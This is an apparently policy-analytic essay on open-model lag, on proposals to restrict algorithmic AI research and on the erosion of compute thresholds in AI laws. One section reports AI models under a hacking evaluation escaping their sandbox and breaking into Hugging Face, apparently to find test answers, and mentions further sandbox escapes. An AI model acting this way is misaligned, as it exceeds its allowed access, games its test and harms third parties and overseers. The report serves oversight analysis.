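Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI averages the lag since January 2026 on its capabilities index. Mozilla looked at the length of tasks that models can complete, using METR's data. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, considered only hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates the nine with public questions from the eight with private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from Artificial Analysis.

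| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on the Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
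| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index, after the end of 2024 | 2 to 3.5 months |

Followers lag leaders by about twice as long on private benchmarks, which outsiders can't practise for, as on public ones. Followers may have more reason than leaders to tune their models to public questions, because a good score is their best advertisement. A regulator who relied on the public figures would expect a dangerous capability to spread months earlier than it probably will, though that error is on the cautious side.

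The choice of test also affects the estimated lag for a single model. DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that it roughly matched GPT-4o, then about seven months old, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old. The estimated gap between American and Chinese models has also changed over time. SCSP's chart, based on Epoch AI's index, shows it narrowing from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widening to 9 by November 2025.

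Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how fast algorithms spread, because a follower can be behind for other reasons, of which compute is the most obvious. Suppose two developers have exactly the same methods, but one has a tenth of the other's compute. If both increase their training compute fourfold a year and the shared algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold. The smaller developer will reach the larger one's present level after

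ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

or about 11 months. If the algorithms improve tenfold a year, it takes seven and a half months. Methods spread instantly in this example, and the follower is still most of a year behind.

By the same arithmetic, a real lag of four months corresponds to a 2.3- to 3.4-fold gap in effective compute. That gap is surprisingly small given that Chinese developers together use about a seventh of the world's AI compute, although national totals are a rough guide to what one company can put into one model. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks or unusually efficient training could partly explain why the gap is so small. SCSP concludes that benchmark data can't separate gains from Chinese developers' own engineering from those due to distillation.

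Access to chips doesn't easily explain Amazon's lag. The company runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and faces no export controls, yet its model Ergo is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have aimed for a cheaper model, started later or lacked people with the right experience. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with popular products may be training their models directly on user feedback, which developers that only publish weights don't have. This could cause a lag even if no methods were secret.

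Developers behind the frontier also progress faster because they can copy the leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the United States slowed its own companies, China would slow down too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is true of the progress they make by copying, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also do original research. A US pause would give them time to catch up that way, so their lag would probably shrink even if both sides slowed down.

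Finally, the lag is counted from the day a leader releases a model, but the leader may have had the method long before then. Raschka mentions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In November 2023, for example, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff were excited about a project called Q*, which later reporting connected to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. If that connection is right, OpenAI had at least an early version of the idea 14 months before R1, more than three times the 130 days between the releases of o1 and R1.

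## Whether governments can restrict algorithmic research directly

Trade secret law doesn't let a company stop a competitor from discovering the same method independently. A government could try to prevent this by making the research illegal, but it would have to act before anyone made the discovery.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

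### What the draft treaty would restrict

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that Olmo 3's larger model slightly exceeds, and require supervision of runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban clusters more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. At a third of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of that size looks harmless. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same cluster would need less than three months to train a model as capable as one that initially took 10^24 FLOP.

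This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They worry particularly about sudden jumps, because steady yearly gains give some warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is far higher. Someone might also find an approach quite different from today's neural networks that works with compute far below any threshold.

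The draft restricts four kinds of research: training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs, methods for training across scattered sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of better ones. An international office would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work, which member states could not fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

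This line would be hard to draw in practice. The transformer came out of research on machine translation, a particular application, and an optimiser that speeds up training for a chatbot may well do the same for a medical model. Words like "significantly" and "dramatically" leave most decisions to the office, which could also revise the categories as the field changes. That flexibility is probably necessary, but researchers could not tell from the treaty alone whether their next experiment was legal.

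Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need to restrict at least some research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Published rates of progress roughly support this, because the compute needed for a given capability halves within eight months when algorithmic efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year. Barnett doesn't specify which research to restrict, but would keep the restrictions as narrow as possible.

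### Finding the researchers

The proposal depends on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. Companies such as Anthropic publish no comparable lists, so the researchers estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff. The number who matter most may be much smaller. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Millions of people know the technical basics, though.

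Barnett thinks these small numbers would also make secret state programmes harder to run, since people would probably notice if a government recruited many of the best-known researchers. States could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar policy would be more expensive in AI, given what companies now offer to recruit researchers.

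*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Rewards for whistleblowers are among the easiest to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The list also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

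A more promising idea is to review the code of every large training run for methods that did not exist before the treaty. A secret group might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to benefit much from it, and large clusters would have inspectors. Software could do the review, so that inspectors would see proprietary details only if something looked wrong. The review would fail against a state with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

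Inspections might not solve that problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. The draft AI treaty would require its Executive Council to agree by consensus before such an inspection. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Both could still use their intelligence agencies, as the treaty expects them to.

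A ban could slow algorithmic progress even if some researchers evaded it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.12-fold (3^0.1), and a tenfold gain would take about 21 years instead of about two. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first, but new methods could still be delayed by years.

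Barnett describes how the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States could also refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes. Even if no such programme existed, this would be a problem because rivals could not confirm its absence. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but their inspectors mostly checked missiles and other hardware, which are much easier to count than ideas.

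The third possibility is that AI systems do the research, and it is the most serious because it removes the need for scarce people. The draft treaty lets existing models keep running because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance such research substantially. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that that judgement is out of date. If a model can do restricted research, inspectors have to monitor what it is used for as well as who trains the next one, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The one advantage is that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than that of people.

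### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on the precedent of nuclear research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

Secrecy had a mixed record even before the Act. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to say so. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, using a design its spies had obtained from the American project. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced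 a credible design in under three years.

The doctrine's main test in court came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked it for about six months. The government then dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

The difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium, along with treaties and inspections, probably does more than secrecy about designs to explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent to these materials in AI is chips. But compute rules may be less effective than controls on nuclear material, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material however good its design, while nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI training.

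The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid an inventor to publish, patent or use an invention. About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, and Scher and colleagues report that hundreds have covered cryptography over the decades. In 1978 the government imposed orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by the inventor Carl Nicolai, then withdrew both within months after public protests. The orders work because inventors bring their inventions to the patent office. An AI company that keeps a training method on its own servers never applies for a patent, so the law would miss the most important methods.

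Even an effective secrecy rule binds only the country that imposes it. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT published essentially the same system, now called RSA, in 1977. By the time GCHQ disclosed Cocks's work in 1997, RSA was already a basis of internet commerce.

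### Export controls on encryption

The United States also tried to control cryptography by restricting exports. Until 1996 its arms regulations classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only weakened products, such as web browsers with 40-bit keys, while American customers could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to try them and found a key in eight days.

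Encryption code was hard to keep inside the United States. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon appeared abroad. US export rules restricted electronic copies but not printed books, so supporters published the source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. The controls had kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for most of a decade, but they also left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys once required for exports, and that attackers could exploit this.

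Courts had meanwhile begun to treat code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in 1999 that the licensing system unlawfully restrained scientific expression, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline for a decision and no adequate court review.

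*Bernstein* offers weaker protection than people often suppose, because the appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but neither case established that the government can never restrict it. A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge might survive a court challenge.

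The question rarely arises under current American export law, which exempts published technology and software, as well as most research intended for publication. Even the 2025 controls on model weights, since withdrawn, exempted weights that anyone could download. The exemption is very large for algorithms, because the rules stop applying to a new optimiser once a developer describes it in a public paper.

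Export law could still cover unpublished methods. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company needs a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign national, even in its own office. If the government put training methods on the control list, companies would have to exclude many of their researchers from the work. Excluding them might slow the spread of methods to other countries, but it would give those researchers a reason to join a competitor abroad.

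### The cryptography pause of 2026

The US government recently obtained a pause in one line of AI research, which again involved cryptography, apparently without using any of these laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these private conversations had been going on since the summer and that the government asked the companies to pause.

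VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but anonymous sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, say that Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October, Google's research came to a near standstill in November, and OpenAI has also paused. They also say the agency is considering broader rules. AI industry researchers would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, the agency would get a first look at any significant finding, and companies would limit what their customers' AI can do to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

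In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They announced no pause and argued that testing their models' ability to break codes gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

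Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should sometimes delay disclosing a discovery to give others time to repair their systems, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have openly tried to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is strong regardless of that interest.

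Part of this argument also applies to training methods. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which is good evidence that a third could. The point about trust applies less well, because defenders can replace a broken cipher but may have nothing to repair when researchers find a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

This difference also limits what the pause shows about AI research in general. The pause covered a small field led by a few companies that reported their own results. Sam Altman, who leads one of them, said in a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. A restriction on code-breaking can also end once important systems have switched to new standards, which might take years, while the draft treaty could need to last for decades.

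Even here it was difficult to keep the secret while acting on it. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their switch. The operators needed the warning, but it also revealed to every foreign intelligence service that there was something to find. The scope of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic published AI-assisted results on another kind of cryptography on 30 November, during its reported pause. The company says these results are unrelated to the weaknesses, so the pause may not have covered them.

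Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that prominent industry figures and independent experts think controls on the research would backfire by harming national security.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious legal objection to the draft treaty is that its bans on teaching and publishing raise a free speech problem in the United States. Scher and colleagues point out that the born secret doctrine has survived since 1946 and that its constitutionality is still unresolved. They suggest starting with research funding and publication. Restricting funding is safer, since a government can decline to pay for research without silencing anyone, but leading AI companies fund their own research. A ban on running certain experiments on monitored chips would restrict conduct more than speech, so it would probably be easier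 to defend in court than a ban on papers.

Scientists object more broadly that they find mistakes through open criticism, and that useful results turn up in places nobody predicted. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to spare other fields almost entirely, though they expect the restrictions within AI to be fairly broad. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily accepted limits on experiments that combined genes from different organisms, including a ban on the most dangerous ones. However, the biologists were mainly restricting procedures and could do the experiments later under safer conditions, whereas the AI treaty would restrict the knowledge itself.

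Restrictions could also hold back safety research, because it often uses the methods they would restrict. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. When OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Because the technique could substitute for a more than hundredfold increase in model size, the draft treaty might have required an official to prohibit it.

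The treaty's supporters can reply that such work could continue as "controlled" research, and that a halt would give safety researchers time they now lack. Scher and colleagues make progress on safety a condition for lifting the restrictions. This reply is fairly convincing for studies of existing models, which would remain the most capable under a successful halt, but less so for methods meant to control much stronger models, because researchers could not build those models to test them. Scher and colleagues would accept that limitation because they think it is more dangerous to build such models before anyone can control them.

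The last objection is that officials who can interview researchers, search their computers and decide what they may study could use the same authority against political opponents. Scher lists repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks of the verification methods. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse through international oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency.

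How persuasive that answer is depends mostly on how soon one expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be giving up freedom now to avoid a concentration of power that might never happen. Recent events also make the proposed safeguards look fragile. VandeHei reports that the US government has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the agency's caution over encryption. A rule that gave the NSA the first look at new ways to break codes would also favour the NSA, since its work includes breaking codes.

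## What happens to a compute threshold as software improves

Legislators have mostly attached duties to AI models whose training took more than a set number of FLOP, and few have tried to restrict algorithmic research. How well laws with these thresholds work depends on how long the thresholds stay meaningful.

### The laws and their numbers

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for systemic risks, reduce any it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results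 or its number of business users. And it can change the threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms or hardware, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about certain safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. LegiScan's *Bill Text* describes a channel through which they can send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Three other American laws or drafts use almost the same definitions.

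| Law | Compute line | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
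| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | As in California | Bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives |

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had reached it then, and xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for either number, which seems fair, since nobody has shown that models become dangerous at a particular level of compute.

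California legislators narrowed SB 53 as they amended it. They first added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee. A later Assembly analysis shows that they then raised the test to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. The Department of Technology must now recommend updates every year, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

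New York's law originally applied only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million, and it covered some distilled models too. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026. Dropping the cost test was probably wise. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, and if chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, the price falls below $100 million in about two years. A model could then have fallen outside the law even without better algorithms. The bill that preceded SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar flaw, because fewer models would have met its cost test as the price of compute fell. It covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million, and it raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

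### How quickly a fixed line erodes

Suppose a capability takes T FLOP today, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes T / r^t. A smaller amount of compute, N, is enough once T / r^t = N, so:

t = log(T/N) / log(r)

If T is 10^26 and N is 10^24, then T/N is 100. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, t = log(100) / log(3), or about 4.2 years. The table shows how long smaller amounts of compute would take to match what 10^26 can achieve today, using three rates from the published range.

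| Compute that becomes sufficient | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's line) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (about what Olmo 3 took) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^22 FLOP (one H100 for a year) | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The bottom row is the least reliable because the formula assumes that a gain works equally well at every scale, but the largest gains so far have needed a lot of compute. The formula also assumes that whoever is trying to catch up has the leaders' methods and data.

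The same formula shows how long a law covers a capability. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the compute needed to reach it stays above California's threshold of 10^26 for about two years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest. If it first appears at exactly 10^26, the next efficiency improvement brings it below the threshold.

This has already happened at the European line. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later with comparable abilities, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion:

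Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 was trained with almost four times the compute threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 with a third of it. The European Commission could still designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 individually, but an American state that relied on compute alone could not.

The Center for Data Innovation points out that a fixed compute threshold also misses many distilled models and the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions.

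### More models above the line

Growing compute budgets cause the opposite problem, because more models cross a fixed threshold. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and then quadruples its compute each year, it passes 10^26 in about 20 months. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028.

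The Center for Data Innovation considers this over-inclusive because legislators meant the threshold to cover a handful of systems. Many developers whose models were well behind the leading ones would have to write risk frameworks and pay for audits, and regulators would have less time for each developer.

Whether 200 models are too many depends on the purpose of the law. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was worrying in 2025, one trained with the same compute and better methods in 2030 should be more capable. It's odd to call the newer model harmless because others are more capable still, unless defenders have adapted in the meantime.

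A compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, but rise with developers' compute budgets if it is meant to cover only the leading few. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^26 FLOP, algorithms become three times more efficient each year, and the leading developers' compute budgets grow fourfold each year. After three years, the capability threshold should be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the threshold for leading developers should be 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 1,700 times higher.

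California has chosen to focus on the leading AI developers for now. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. The EU also defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, but its compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

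### Most Claude models of 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people outside the company generally overestimate the compute that goes into Claude. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had taken far less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent rise in capability to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026).

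*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. SB 53 counts compute the same way, so for most of these models, the law did not require the report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model. This is the clearest evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 misses models at the frontier, and it comes less than two years after the first model crossed that threshold.

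McCandlish did not name the models below the threshold, and "most" may not include the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP each. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and needs a safety framework, even though many of its products fall outside the law. Anthropic also hasn't published how much each new method contributed, so outsiders can't work out a yearly rate of improvement from the announcement.

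Nesov earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks several of them took less than a third of that. If someone who follows the subject closely can be this far off, a regulator without access to company records probably could not tell which models the law covers. Projections of how many models will pass 10^26 FLOP are also somewhat doubtful, since they rely largely on outside estimates.

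Number formats may explain part of the error. Chips can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and SB 53 counts every operation equally. The same cluster running for the same time could therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on the number format, which nobody outside the company can see.

backslashN calls the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another reader concluded that secret projects must be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

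Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is beyond any cluster small enough to hide easily today. But by the formula above, if efficiency improved threefold to tenfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10^25 FLOP in another one to two years, so this protection would be temporary. The requirement would take longer to fall below a much lower treaty limit, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

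### A line at 10^25

In June, Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP. This would presumably bring many more of its own models under the law, since most of those it released in 2026 were below 10^26. DeepSeek-V3 would still be well below the threshold, and so would Beam if only its pretraining counted. Efficiency gains of threefold to tenfold a year would also offset the cut in only a year or two.

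David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the rules would apply to developers of much less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb the expense more easily than small ones.

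McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with 10^27. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, then they used less than ten times the compute set by a threshold of 10^25.

The concern about cost is stronger, because writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs about as much for a company with fifty employees as for one with five thousand. But 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.4 million hours on an H100, or $17 million at $2 an hour, so the threshold would not affect hobbyists or most university laboratories. And if the $500 million revenue test stayed in place, small companies would avoid the heaviest duties at either threshold. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a federal law that lowered the compute threshold and had no revenue test.

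### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally prevent hacking switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They worked their way to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently because they reasoned it might store the answers to the test. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

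That threshold depends on the kind of incident as well as the size of the model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report because California's law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, meaning a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. No such harm occurred at Hugging Face, so KQED's first reason is right for these three.

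The fourth kind requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which must be the exclusion KQED means. But OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and KQED itself notes that nobody told the models to leave the test environment. KQED's second reason is much weaker than its first, because a regulator could reasonably have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The regulator would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploiting a flaw, and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

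Training compute could have been a separate reason the hack did not have to be reported. The reporting duty applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI does not usually publish the training compute of its models. If the models involved were below that threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report anything they did. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, or removing it, would not by itself have brought the hack under the law, because the hack would still not have met the harm test.

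The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 used the same 10^26 threshold but defined incidents more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The hack would have been more likely to meet that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that replacing the vetoed bill with a narrower law was a mistake.

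OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would close the gap more directly than any change to the FLOP threshold.

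California's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments. It recommends wider incident reporting, baseline state standards for all AI companies, and independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

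If standards applied to every AI company, regulators would not have to choose a threshold. But the state could not inspect them all, so officials would probably use some measure of size to decide which to inspect first.

### A first filter or a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that compute thresholds, as governments had designed them, were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and because nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

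Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform larger ones. Training Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it a few months later with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. Hooker also observed that many techniques improve a model's answers after training without adding to the compute counted toward a threshold.

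Newsom had made a related argument when he vetoed the 2024 bill. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look, while tests of the model itself determine what its developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider can check it at least roughly, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. It also rises with the cost of training, so rules based on it mostly affect companies that can afford to comply.

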